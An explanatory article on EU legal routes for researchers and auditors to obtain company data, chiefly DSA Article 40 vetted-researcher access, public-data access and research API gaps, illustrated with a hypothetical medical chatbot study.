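# Researcher access to company data under EU law, and what it allows outside auditors of AI systems to examine

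## What does it mean to have access to a company's data under EU law?

European Union law gives people outside a company a few ways to obtain data that the company holds, but it gives researchers no general right of access. Access depends on who asks, which company holds the data and what the data will be used for. The two laws that matter most to researchers are the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation on online platforms and search engines, and the Data Act, a 2023 regulation that mainly covers data from connected devices such as cars and watches. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, also opens companies to inspection, mainly by regulators.

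These rights are recent. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), says in its *FAQs* (2025) that before the DSA, outside studies of the risks platforms pose to society relied on whatever the platforms volunteered, which limited what anyone could study.

EU law does not settle what "data" means. The Data Act defines it broadly, as "any digital representation of acts, facts or information", but the Digital Services Act (DSA) does not define it. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platform companies exploit this gap by treating data as aggregated, anonymised, ready-made datasets, which poorly suit qualitative research in the humanities and social sciences. "Access" may mean having a copy of the data on the researcher's own server, or analysing the data in a secure computing environment without ever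 receiving them.

### Why outsiders want internal data

Suppose a university team suspects that a popular chatbot gives harmful medical advice. Without the company's help, the team can write a few thousand questions about drug doses and chest pain, put them to the chatbot and ask doctors to grade the answers. This would give an error rate for those questions, in that week, on that version of the product.

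Questioning the chatbot would not show which patients received which answers. Real patients ask vague questions, forget to mention their other medicines and carry on for twenty messages, and only the company's records can show how many of them received a dangerous answer. The team also cannot see how the company built the system. Training material, hidden instructions and safety filters all shape an answer, so the team cannot tell from outside whether a fault comes from the model or from a filter that somebody switched off. Nor do the answers show what the company already knew. If an internal test found the same fault a year earlier, that would matter a great deal to the case, but the team cannot reliably get the test report by questioning the chatbot.

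To examine more than the interface shows, the team could rely on a right to demand data, a permission to use data it already has, a regulator's power to inspect, or the company's consent. People often call all four "data access", but they differ in who decides whether the data can be examined.

### A right to demand data

A right to demand data legally obliges the company to provide them. The right that most directly serves researchers is in Article 40 of the DSA (European Parliament and Council of the EU). It lets "vetted researchers", whom a regulator has approved for a particular project, obtain internal data. A wider group, including researchers at non-profit bodies, can obtain data that are publicly accessible on the service's interface.

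The regulator is the Digital Services Coordinator, an independent national authority that each member state has appointed to supervise the DSA. Coordinators assess researchers' applications and act as intermediaries between them and the companies, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's coordinator. The coordinator of the country where the company has its EU establishment makes the final decision, even if the researchers work elsewhere.

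Article 40 applies only to very large platforms and search engines, which are services that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. If a service stays below the threshold for an uninterrupted year, the Commission must end the designation, and researchers lose their right to its data. Article 40 would therefore not cover a chatbot with ten million users in the EU, even if it gave terrible medical advice.

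The research must also concern a systemic risk, meaning a risk to society that stems from the design, functioning or use of a very large service. The DSA lists four groups of such risks:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm to public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being, together with gender-based violence.

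Dangerous medical advice easily fits the last group. It is harder to say whether the chatbot itself fits. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large search engine, with duties that start in January 2027. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the 159.1 million people who use its search function are only part of its European user base, and that the ordinary chat does not necessarily search the web. So the team has a good claim to the relevant data if ChatGPT looks up a dose online and gets it wrong, but a weaker claim if the model produces the wrong dose without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess anyway. That seems reasonable, since a patient sees a single product and may not notice whether an answer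 came from a search, but the Commission will have to settle the point through its supervision.

Other rights to demand data belong to people who are not researchers, so the team would have to work through them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, patients can request their own personal data, including their conversations, and pass them on. Under the Data Act, the owner of a connected device can demand the data it generates. This would help if the chatbot ran on a wearable glucose monitor, for example, because the Act covers virtual assistants insofar as they interact with a connected product. The Act also lets public authorities demand company data in cases of exceptional need, such as an epidemic, and share them with researchers. These duties fall on the data holder, the person or company with the right or obligation to use the data and make them available.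 A newer regulation, the European Health Data Space, will let researchers apply to national bodies for health data once its rules on research use take effect.

### A permission to use data

A permission to use data lets someone use data they already have or can already access, but doesn't require anyone to hand data over. For example, the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy texts for automated analysis if they already have lawful access to them. The GDPR likewise makes allowances for scientific research on personal data, subject to safeguards.

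The medical team needs permission to analyse the chat histories that volunteers have donated. The histories contain health information, which the GDPR protects especially strictly, so the team must have a lawful ground such as the volunteers' explicit consent. That ground does not entitle the team to obtain the millions of other conversations from the company.

The Data Act's preamble distinguishes access to data from permission to use them, referring to laws "providing for access to and authorising the use of data" for scientific research. The GDPR's allowances for science do not give researchers a right to obtain data from a company, and a successful request for data does not settle every question about their use. Where a device's data concern someone other than the user who requests them, the Data Act allows the data holder to release them only if there is a valid legal basis under the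 GDPR. Vetted researchers under the DSA must likewise describe how they will protect personal data before they receive any.

### A regulator's power to inspect

Regulators can often see far more than researchers, but only for their own purposes. Under the DSA, the Commission and the coordinator in the company's country of establishment can require any data they need to check compliance. They can also require the company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithmic systems. Very large services must assess their systemic risks every year, keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to these regulators on request. If the chatbot company had examined the danger of bad medical advice, its conclusions might well be in those documents.

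The team could report its suspicions and hope that an inspection follows, but it could not see what the inspectors examine. The DSA allows regulators to use what they obtain this way only for monitoring and assessing compliance, and requires them to take account of trade secrets, personal data and the security of the service. The inspection may eventually lead to a useful public decision, but other scientists cannot reanalyse the data from a summary of findings.

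The AI Act mostly works through this kind of power. It places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes as models that "display significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Large models that generate text or images are typical examples. The rules for such models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The Commission's AI Office supervises them, and amendments in force since 27 July 2026 expanded its enforcement powers, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports. Researchers have no matching right to demand a provider's data.

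The DSA and the AI Act both use the term "systemic risk", but they mean different things by it. Under the DSA, the size of a service's audience decides whether the rules on systemic risk apply. For the AI Act, the European Commission describes systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. A modest model inside a very popular search engine could therefore raise systemic risks under the DSA but not under the AI Act. From here on, the term has its DSA meaning unless the text expressly refers to the AI Act.

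### Access that the company grants

A company can also grant access voluntarily. It might give the medical team anonymised conversations, a test account without the usual limits, or a meeting with the engineers who wrote the safety filters. The Data Act does not affect voluntary data exchanges between private and public bodies, and it permits voluntary data-sharing contracts that comply with its rules.

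A company's consent can give outsiders more access than any of the statutory rights, because the parties may agree on anything lawful, including work on unreleased products. But the outsiders then depend on the company, which chooses whom to admit and what to show them. It may also reserve the right to review the results or end the arrangement, so a team that expects to publish unfavourable findings has reason to read the contract closely.

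A company that wants to share data may still be legally barred from doing so. It needs a legal basis under the GDPR to share patients' conversations, for example. For connected devices, the Data Act forbids data holders from passing non-personal product data to third parties except to fulfil their contract with the user, so a willing manufacturer may have to refuse until the device's owner agrees.

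The yearly audit that the DSA requires of very large services is partly compulsory and partly consensual. The company must pay for it and give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. But the company chooses the auditors, as Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. The auditors must meet rules on independence and expertise, and they check compliance with the DSA. A university team that wants to test a hypothesis about drug doses cannot claim the same access.

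### Who enforces the rules

Enforcement depends on the law and the size of the company. The Commission enforces the DSA's special duties for very large services and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, while national authorities supervise smaller platforms. Researchers may therefore deal with both national and EU authorities on one project, because a national coordinator decides whether they get internal data but the Commission has stronger powers if a company disobeys. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, when a researcher complains that a platform has refused access to public data, the Commission gives no opinion on the individual case but considers whether it points to a systemic infringement.

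Each member state designates authorities to handle complaints under the Data Act, and device users can also go to court. Data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, which prevails if it conflicts with the Data Act.

Courts make the final decision in disputes over access, and so far companies have used them more visibly than researchers have. Zalando and Amazon challenged their designation as very large platforms, lost in the EU's General Court and appealed to the Court of Justice. If an appeal succeeded, Article 40 would no longer apply to that company's service. It is unclear whether researchers can sue a platform for breaking the DSA, because EU case law has not yet clarified whether private parties can enforce it in court (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

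### The main laws

The table is current as of early December 2026. The entry on public authorities may change, because the Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would limit these authorities' access to emergencies (Wyber, *What the EU’s Digital Omnibus Means for Researchers*, 2025). The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and talks with the European Parliament are to follow (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

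| Who may ask, and under which law | Whom | Through whom | For what purpose | Does it apply today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted researchers (DSA, Article 40(4)) | Very large platforms and search engines | Digital Services Coordinator | Studying systemic risks and measures against them | Yes, since October 2025 |
| Researchers free of commercial interests (DSA, Article 40(12)) | Very large platforms and search engines | Direct request | Studying systemic risks with publicly accessible data | Yes |
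| Commission and coordinators (DSA, Article 40(1)) | Very large platforms and search engines | Direct request | Checking compliance | Yes, for regulators only |
| Public authorities (Data Act, Article 14) | Data holders | Direct request; researchers go through the authority | Meeting an exceptional need | Yes, amendments pending |
| Users of connected devices (Data Act, Articles 4 and 5) | Data holders | Direct request | Almost any, except building a rival product | Yes |
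| Individuals (GDPR, Articles 15 and 20) | Companies that process their personal data | Direct request | Seeing or moving their own data | Yes |
| Researchers and other applicants (European Health Data Space) | Holders of health data | Health data access body | Research and other listed purposes | Not yet |
| AI Office (AI Act) | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Direct request | Checking compliance | Yes, for regulators only |

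## How does a researcher obtain internal data from a very large platform or search engine?

To obtain internal data under the DSA, a researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, which can order the company to provide the data. Article 40(4) to (11) of the DSA sets out the procedure, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2025, sets detailed, binding technical rules for it. Researchers have been able to apply since 28 October 2025, but no regulator had approved a request by mid-September 2026.

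### What researchers can ask for

Researchers may request any type of data if they meet the conditions for access, according to the Irish coordinator's FAQs for applicants, Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*. The preamble to the delegated regulation gives examples:

- records of what individual users saw and how they responded, with their profiles and networks of contacts;
- data on recommendations, including the data that a service uses to personalise them;
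- data on the targeting and pricing of advertisements;
- results of tests on new features, including A/B tests, in which a company gives two groups of users different versions and compares how they behave;
- data on content moderation, such as archives of moderated posts and logs of changes to the moderation systems;
- prices, quantities and characteristics of the goods and services on a platform.

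Much of this would help the medical team from the earlier example if the chatbot is part of a designated service. Usage logs could show how often real patients asked about doses and what the chatbot told them. A/B test records could show whether the company had compared a cautious version with a more confident one, and which it released. The team could also ask for the data the company used for its yearly risk assessment.

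However, the company can object to a request if it does not have access to the data, for example because the data do not exist or because encryption prevents it from reading them. So the team could ask for the results of an experiment that the company ran last year, but it probably could not make the company run a new one.

Before the procedure opened, the Irish regulator asked researchers what they planned to request. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) drew 116 responses between March and May that year, mostly from universities. Some 57% expected to ask for anonymous data about individual users, 55% for data on a platform's systems or governance, and 45% for summary statistics. About a third wanted data that directly identify people. A quarter expected to request data from outside the EU, which the law allows if applicants explain why they need such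 data to study a risk within the EU.

### The companies' data catalogues

The delegated regulation requires every very large platform and search engine to publish a data catalogue, so that vetted researchers know what data they may request. The catalogue must describe how the data are structured and suggest a suitable means of access for each kind. The company must keep it up to date, in particular to reflect its risk assessments and yearly audits.

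The Commission did not make the catalogue requirement very strict. Companies may reuse documentation they wrote for advertisers or app developers, and the catalogue need not be complete. But the catalogue does not limit what researchers may ask for, and the suggested means of access do not bind the regulator.

The first catalogues seem to be poor. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, discussed them in a conference talk on 16 September 2026. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on the talk, calls them "underdeveloped and highly superficial". GESIS was about to launch a public monitor of the catalogues. Until the catalogues improve, researchers have to guess what a company records about its users and ask for that. Weller considered this especially difficult for search engines, whose internal data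 outsiders understand less well than those of social media.

The catalogues' weakness lends some support to Annabell's argument about the missing definition of "data", which the delegated regulation does not supply either. Annabell calls the word a "floating signifier", the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a word whose meaning rival groups compete to fix. On this view, a dispute over a dataset's format is partly a dispute about who controls the research. A company that lists only tables of counts in its catalogue suggests that its internal guidelines, or the wording of individual posts, are not data.

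Researchers have a fairly good legal answer to that suggestion. The preamble's examples include archives of moderated content and logs of changes, which are not ready-made statistics, and the regulator makes the final decision on a request. But the examples have less legal force than an article, and the regulator knows far less than the company about what the company stores. I expect narrow definitions to cause the most harm early, when researchers decide what to ask for.

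### The application and its seven conditions

Researchers apply through an online portal that the Commission runs. They request vetted researcher status and the data in the same application. A team that wants to compare several services must submit a separate application for each.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU set seven conditions in Article 40(8), and applicants must meet all of them:

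1. They are affiliated to a research organisation.
2. They are independent from commercial interests.
3. They disclose the funding of the research.
4. They can keep the data secure and confidential and protect personal data, and they describe the measures they have taken.
5. They need the data for the period requested, the request is proportionate, and the results will contribute to the purpose in condition 6.
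6. They will use the data to study systemic risks in the EU and the measures against them.
7. They commit to publishing their results free of charge within a reasonable period, subject to the privacy rights of the service's users.

Some of these conditions require little more than paperwork. Under the delegated regulation, researchers can prove their affiliation with an employment contract and support their claim to independence with a signed declaration, but disclosing a commercial interest does not make them independent of it. In the funding statement, they must name the funder and give the amount and duration of the funding. A team can apply while its grant is still under evaluation.

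The fourth and fifth conditions take much more work. Applicants must explain why they need each kind of data and why a smaller request would not do. If they could get the same data elsewhere, they must justify asking the company, for instance by showing that the other source is unreliable. They must also say what could go wrong with the data and how they would prevent it. According to Bruns, Weller told her audience that applicants must follow ISO 27001 and 27002, two international standards on information security, though Article 40 mentions neither.

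Requests for personal data also need a legal basis under the GDPR. Under the delegated regulation, that basis can be a task in the public interest or the researchers' legitimate interests, with further grounds for sensitive data such as health records. The regulation suggests that researchers show they have considered the risks by providing a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of how a project could harm the people in the data. The company already has a valid GDPR basis for sharing the data, because the regulation treats its duty to share as a legal obligation.

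### Which regulator decides

A team at a Dutch university that wants data from a company established in Ireland can apply to either country's coordinator. If it applies in the Netherlands, the Dutch coordinator makes an initial assessment and forwards the file to the Irish coordinator, which must take that assessment into account but makes the final decision. The law firm Matheson describes the initial assessment as a preliminary view, which may include an opinion on whether the application is complete, and the Irish coordinator's assessment as a full examination of the evidence.

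Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, encourages researchers in the EU to apply through the regulator in their own country. A national regulator can more easily tell whether a local institute counts as a research organisation and where its money comes from, and Coimisiún na Meán expects many applications. At the time of its survey, it was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, including the seven that interested researchers most. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that the number of designations has since risen to 28.

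Applying through the coordinator in a researcher's own country does not bring the application under that country's law. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team applied through the Dutch coordinator for TikTok data and expected Dutch administrative law to protect them. They learned that the Dutch assessment was a non-binding opinion and that the whole procedure fell under Irish law. This mattered because the Irish regulator accepts documents only in English or Irish (Coimisiún na Meán, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*). The team members were full-time staff at two universities, but they failed to prove it because their employment documents were in another language.

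Irish law allows some correction of an application, because the regulator may require further information from the applicant at any time before it decides (*Broadcasting Act 2009*, as published by the Law Reform Commission, 2009). Researchers outside the EU can also apply, but they have no home coordinator and must apply directly in the country where the company is established.

### The reasoned request and the company's reply

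If an application succeeds, the coordinator in the company's country grants the researchers vetted status and sends the company a reasoned request. The request sets the deadline for access to begin, the date it ends and the means of access, and summarises the research topic and the data. The coordinator must publish an overview of the request on the portal, which should help later applicants see what has worked.

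The company then has 15 days to request an amendment. It can argue only that it has no access to the data or that sharing them would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, in particular trade secrets. In either case, it must propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the purpose. The coordinator has 15 days to decide.

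The delegated regulation allows a company that disagrees with the decision to ask for mediation. The coordinator may decline to take part. If it agrees, the two sides choose an impartial mediator, whom the company pays, and the coordinator may invite the researchers to join. An agreement can lead to a modified request. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands.

The company can also go to court before, during or after mediation. The amendment procedure covers objections to particular data, so a company that thinks a researcher is entitled to none may need a different route. In Ireland, it may have to appeal against the reasoned request itself under the Broadcasting Act, within tight time limits, according to a Matheson article republished by Mondaq. Researchers could then have the regulator's approval but still have to wait for a court ruling.

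If a company disobeys, the Commission is responsible for enforcement. It has fined X for breaches that included how the company handled researchers' access to public data, but nobody has yet tested whether the Commission will enforce a reasoned request.

### How the data reach the researchers

The coordinator chooses the means of access case by case, according to how sensitive the data are. The company may send the data to the researchers through a secure file transfer or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. For more sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, from which researchers cannot take a copy of the data. The company or a third party may operate this environment.

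A company that hosts the environment could in principle make the work very difficult, for example by providing too little computing power. The delegated regulation addresses some of these problems. The operator must document that it provides enough computing power for the project, gives each researcher a personal login and keeps records of their access. The company must supply the codebooks and other documents that researchers need to understand the data. It may not restrict their analytical software or impose its own deletion rules unless the reasoned request specifies this.

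Many researchers seem to have expected more convenient access. In Coimisiún na Meán's survey, 67% thought an API would suit their project, and 61% thought a transfer to their own organisation's servers would. Only a third expected to use a secure environment run by the company, and a third expected to use one run by somebody else. Only about 39% had access to such an environment. Since more than half planned to request pseudonymised data about individuals, which the GDPR still treats as personal, some may face stricter arrangements than they planned for.

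Vetted researchers must apply again to add a team member, extend the period of access or use the data for a second project. According to Coimisiún na Meán, they also cannot share the data with colleagues outside the application or with journal reviewers. This restriction makes the results hard to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that very sensitive studies may need new forms of peer review, since reviewers would otherwise have to trust an analysis they cannot repeat.

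Access normally ends on the date in the reasoned request. The coordinator can end it earlier if an investigation shows that a researcher no longer meets the seven conditions, for example because of a new job in industry. It can act on information from third parties, and Article 40 does not bar the company from providing such information. Before ending access, the coordinator must let the researcher respond to its findings.

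### How long it should take

Suppose the medical team applies on Tuesday 12 January 2027 for data from a company established in Ireland. The table assumes that everyone uses the full time allowed and that messages arrive the day they are sent. Working days exclude weekends and Irish public holidays. The law does not fix the time between the request and access, so the table assumes that the coordinator allows five weeks and that this period restarts after an objection or mediation.

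| Step | Time allowed | No objection | Objection | Objection and mediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team applies | | 12 January | 12 January | 12 January |
| Coordinator sends reasoned request | 80 working days | 10 May | 10 May | 10 May |
| Company requests an amendment | 15 days | | 25 May | 25 May |
| Coordinator decides on the amendment | 15 days | | 9 June | 9 June |
| Company requests mediation | 5 working days | | | 16 June |
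| Mediation begins | 20 working days | | | 14 July |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days | | | 8 September |
| Team gets access | Set by the coordinator | 14 June | 14 July | 13 October |
| Company confirms access to the coordinator | 3 working days | 17 June | 19 July | 18 October |

The team would wait about five months if the company cooperated, six if it objected and nine if the dispute went to mediation. The last figure assumes that the company's duty to give access is suspended during mediation. The delegated regulation does not expressly suspend it, but it makes the coordinator's decision the basis for "further steps" after a failed mediation, which suggests that access would wait.

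The process can take longer than nine months. In justified cases, the coordinator can take more than 80 working days if it tells the researchers why and gives a new date, and the regulation sets no limit on the extension. Possible reasons include transfers of personal data outside the EU and risks to the EU's security. A court case could add much more time. Even the ordinary timetable would use up a noticeable part of a doctoral student's three years of funding, and that timetable starts only when the application is ready.

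### What has happened so far

The Commission and the coordinators met the companies on 19 May 2026 to prepare for the first requests. By then the coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, and the topics included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. According to a Commission official cited in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026), no researcher had yet obtained access, but regulators were getting closer to granting it after a difficult start.

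Four months later, Weller said in her talk, as Bruns noted, that regulators had still approved none of the requests for internal data and often went through several rounds of questions with applicants before even considering approval. No coordinator appears to have announced an approval between then and early December 2026. An approval should be fairly easy to notice, since the coordinator has to publish an overview of each reasoned request.

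This record looks worse than a simple backlog because all 49 applications should have received a decision by the time of Weller's talk, unless the regulator had extended the deadline or the applicants had withdrawn. The official count ended on 19 May, and the 80 working days for an application filed that day ran out around 10 September. There is no public breakdown of how many applications had their deadlines extended or were withdrawn.

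At least one application had already failed. Goanta and Iamnitchi wanted to study how paid political content on TikTok may have affected the 2024 Romanian presidential election, a subject on which the Commission had opened its own investigation. Their team was made up of two computer scientists and a lawyer, and two of the three had taken part in a pilot on this procedure. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface did not reliably deliver, and for internal data on reported content, sharing outside the platform and the enforcement of TikTok's rules.

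They applied on the day the portal opened and received a refusal from the Irish regulator on 19 February 2026. The regulator found that they had failed five of the seven conditions. They had not provided proof of affiliation, and they had not said enough about their independence from commercial interests, their security measures, their need for the data and the period requested, or how they would publish results without endangering personal data. The team had used the same data management standards that had won it research grants.

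### Why has nobody obtained data yet?

One explanation is that the regulators are being careful because logs of what people watch and whom they know can reveal their politics, health or sexuality, and a leak could not be undone. A company can also challenge an approval in court, so the Irish regulator has good reason to make sure its first reasoned request is sound. Goanta and Iamnitchi largely accept this view, although they lost. They describe access as a legal procedure with a very high burden of proof, and think citizens would be disappointed if researchers could get such sensitive data without strict safeguards.

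The other explanation is that the procedure is too demanding for small teams. Before it opened, Coimisiún na Meán asked researchers what might stop them from applying, and 58% named funding, 47% the application process and 45% the compliance requirements. A third lacked infrastructure or legal support. Some 43% worried about legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying the companies, which a simpler application process would not resolve. Only 16% had full funding for the research they planned.

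Late guidance made applying harder for the first researchers. On 20 February 2026, one day after the TikTok refusal, MLex reported on Ireland's guidance for applicants in *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026). By December the regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had produced a third version, which is available on its website. Researchers who apply now have a better idea of what the regulator expects.

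The number of applications supports the second explanation more clearly than the refusals do. In the survey, 103 researchers said they expected to submit 448 applications in the first six months. In almost seven months, the coordinators received 49 in total, about a ninth as many. The survey was informal, and people often plan more than they do, especially before they have seen the rules. Still, careful vetting cannot directly explain why researchers submitted so few applications. It may well explain the slow progress of the 49, but without published decisions it is hard to tell necessary caution from excessive demands.

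In the TikTok case, the regulator had a serious reason to ask how the team would protect data on reported content, but a short letter could have fixed the problem with the language of the employment documents. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to treat an application as the work of the whole institution and to involve its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. When several universities take part, they may also need contracts that settle who is liable for a leak. A large university can probably manage this, but a three-person team at a small institute may reasonably decide to study something else.

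## What publicly accessible data can researchers collect, and do platforms allow it?

Article 40(12) of the DSA lets researchers ask very large platforms and search engines for data that anyone can see on the service, such as posts, comments, view counts and user profiles, without a regulator's approval. But the companies decide on the applications and run the tools, and many researchers think they allow less access than the law requires. X has turned down most applicants, and TikTok's and Meta's research interfaces leave out part of what ordinary users see.

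### Who may ask

Researchers applying under Article 40(12) must meet four of the seven conditions for vetted researchers: commercial independence, funding, data security and proportionality. They do not have to belong to a research organisation or promise to publish their results free of charge, so both universities and charities that study elections can apply.

The permitted purpose for public data is slightly narrower than for internal data. Vetted researchers may use internal data to study systemic risks and the measures companies take against them, whereas the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency describes the purpose of Article 40(12), which covers public data, as detecting, identifying and understanding the risks. A team that wants to count TikTok videos with dangerous medical advice clearly qualifies. A team that wants to test whether TikTok's warning labels work would have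 to explain how the answer helps people understand the risk, which should not be very hard.

Researchers apply directly to the company, which must give access without undue delay but has no fixed deadline. There is no common portal, and each company has its own form, criteria and contract. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) summarises what earlier studies and a 2024 Commission report found about these procedures. Researchers described unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months, and some platforms wanted to see drafts before publication. Platforms also refused projects on the ground that they did not contribute exclusively to the study of systemic risks in the EU.

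That last ground looks weak. Researchers must use the data solely for research that contributes to understanding a systemic risk, but this condition doesn't stop the same research from contributing to something else. A study of vaccine rumours, for example, can help public health and also interest linguists. Still, the company first decides whether its critics may study it, and a researcher who disagrees can only complain to a regulator or go to court.

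### Which data are public?

The DSA does not define "publicly accessible", though some cases are clear. The medical team from the earlier example could use Article 40(12) to ask TikTok for videos in which people pass on a chatbot's advice about drug doses, but not to get patients' own conversations with the chatbot, because the public cannot see them.

The disputes concern material that many people can see but that the company does not treat as public. Meta's research tool, the Meta Content Library, used to give researchers full access only to data from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 in November 2025. The library also excludes age-restricted posts, which Meta says are not publicly accessible. TikTok includes public accounts of any size but excludes creators under 18.

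Follower counts are a poor guide to influence on a service that recommends posts to strangers, though a follower threshold has some merit, since a person with sixty followers may not expect to appear in a research database. Bekavac and Mayer suggest testing instead whether a post comes from a public account and the platform recommends it beyond the author's network. This seems a better test, because the platform has already treated such a post as suitable for a general audience.

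Bekavac and Mayer also want researchers to receive all the metadata that a platform sends to a user's browser along with a post, even if the screen never displays it. For one Instagram post they counted 236 such fields, of which Meta's programming interface provided 100. The names of some missing fields suggest that they record moderation decisions, limits on sharing and the detection of AI-generated content. Such fields could be very useful for checking whether Instagram recognised a fake video as AI-made and what it did next, but Meta does not document them, so Bekavac and Mayer had to guess their meaning from their names.

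Researchers also have a weaker legal claim to the hidden fields than to the posts. Article 40(12) covers data that are publicly accessible in a service's online interface, and a company can reasonably argue that this excludes a code no user reads. Researchers who need such labels may do better to request them as internal data, although that procedure is slower.

In February 2026 the Berlin Court of Appeal ordered X to give researchers specific public data, including the text and time of posts, their authors' profile names, likes, reposts and replies, the public notes that users attach to misleading posts, and details of accounts and their followers. The list was based on what the researchers had asked for, so the court did not have to decide the limits of what counts as public data.

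### How fast is real time?

Companies must provide data in real time where this is technically possible. Bekavac and Mayer report that new TikTok videos can take up to 48 hours to appear in TikTok's research interface, and that posts from newly created accounts can take up to four days to appear in Meta's. TikTok's view and follower counts may lag behind the live figures by up to ten days.

Suppose someone uploads a fake video of a candidate on the Friday evening before a Sunday election. Researchers who rely on TikTok's interface may not find it until Sunday evening, after the polls have closed. If TikTok removes the video on Saturday, they may never find it. The same delays keep live streams and Instagram Stories (posts that normally vanish after a day) out of both interfaces. Since the platforms show all this to ordinary users immediately, it is probably technically possible to show it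 to researchers sooner, though a company might answer that checking and indexing the data takes time.

### What the research interfaces leave out

Bekavac and Mayer, of the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, measured the gap between what users see and what researchers can retrieve. They created one TikTok account and one Instagram account, both operated by software. The TikTok account followed German political accounts before the February 2025 federal election, and the Instagram account followed American ones before the November 2024 presidential election. The software scrolled through the recommended posts, used a language model to identify political ones and liked them, as an interested user might. It saved everything the platforms sent to the browser. In over 200 hours, it collected more than 4,000 posts.

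Between March and June 2025, the researchers looked for the same posts through the official research interfaces. This was simple on TikTok, where they could look up each video by its number. Meta's tool uses its own identifiers, so they had to match posts by account, caption and date. They manually checked the 79 posts that had no caption.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts available to researchers | About 75% | About 50% |
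| Share of metadata fields available for those posts | 17% | 42% |
| Limit on requests | 1,000 a day | 1,000 a week |
| Limit on records | 100,000 a day | 500,000 a week, with a separate limit of 500,000 comments |

The figure for Instagram is out of date because it reflects the old threshold of 25,000 followers, which excluded 49% of the posts. Bekavac and Mayer calculate that the current threshold of 100 followers would exclude only about 2.5%. Other rules may still exclude some posts, but Meta's tool has probably improved a good deal since the study.

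The quarter of videos missing from TikTok's interface may have a different cause, because 23% of the videos were no longer available on TikTok itself when the researchers checked on 4 March 2025. Somebody had deleted them or made them private, for example. The interface may therefore have returned nearly everything still online. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that their figures include such losses and say they cannot separate the causes, because the platforms do not explain why a post is missing.

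The metadata figures are also rough. The TikTok figure comes from a comparison other researchers made in July 2023, and the Instagram figure comes from a single post. The study used only one account per platform, each set up as an adult man in Switzerland interested in elections, so the gaps may be larger or smaller for other users. Risks to children, for instance, may be harder to study on an interface that leaves out creators under 18.

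#### Should researchers get deleted posts?

Bekavac and Mayer think researchers should have access to posts that are no longer online, because many of the missing TikTok videos had already reached a large audience. Between about a third and two fifths of them had passed 100,000 plays. Political videos also disappeared more often, with 54% still online at the last check, compared with 79% of the others. This comparison needs some caution, because political videos made up only about a tenth of the feed and the language model's instructions focused on support for one party, the AfD.

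Without deleted posts, a study of hate speech mostly covers what moderators missed, which makes it difficult to judge how much hate speech there was or how quickly the platform acted. But a deleted post is no longer publicly accessible in the ordinary sense, and the author may have had a good reason to remove it. The platforms' contracts require researchers to erase material that has disappeared from the platform. TikTok requires them to refresh their data at least every 30 days, and Meta sends them lists of posts to erase. One compromise would be to let researchers keep what they lawfully collected while it was public, under stricter security, but require them to publish only aggregate results.

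#### Limits on the work itself

Collecting the comments on just a few of the study's ten most discussed posts would use up Meta's weekly allowance of records, since each post had between about 240,000 and 3.2 million comments. Both companies make researchers work in controlled computing environments and restrict combining platform data with other sources. Researchers often need approval for their code, and the companies review results before anyone can export them.

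Vetted researchers are better protected because the delegated regulation stops companies from restricting researchers' analytical software unless the regulator agrees. Researchers may face tighter technical controls on public posts than on internal records, probably because companies set their own terms for public data, while a regulator sets the terms for internal data.

### May researchers scrape the data instead?

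Scraping means collecting data automatically from a website or app without using an interface the company provides for that purpose. It avoids many of the gaps above because the researcher saves each post at the time a user would have seen it. Bekavac and Mayer could not have done their study without scraping.

TikTok's research terms confine researchers to its official tools, and Meta prohibits automated collection outside its library. Researchers who accept these terms in effect agree not to check independently whether the official data are complete. Bekavac and Mayer disclose that their study conflicts with the terms and defend it as a necessary check. They used invented accounts instead of real people's feeds and published only aggregate figures.

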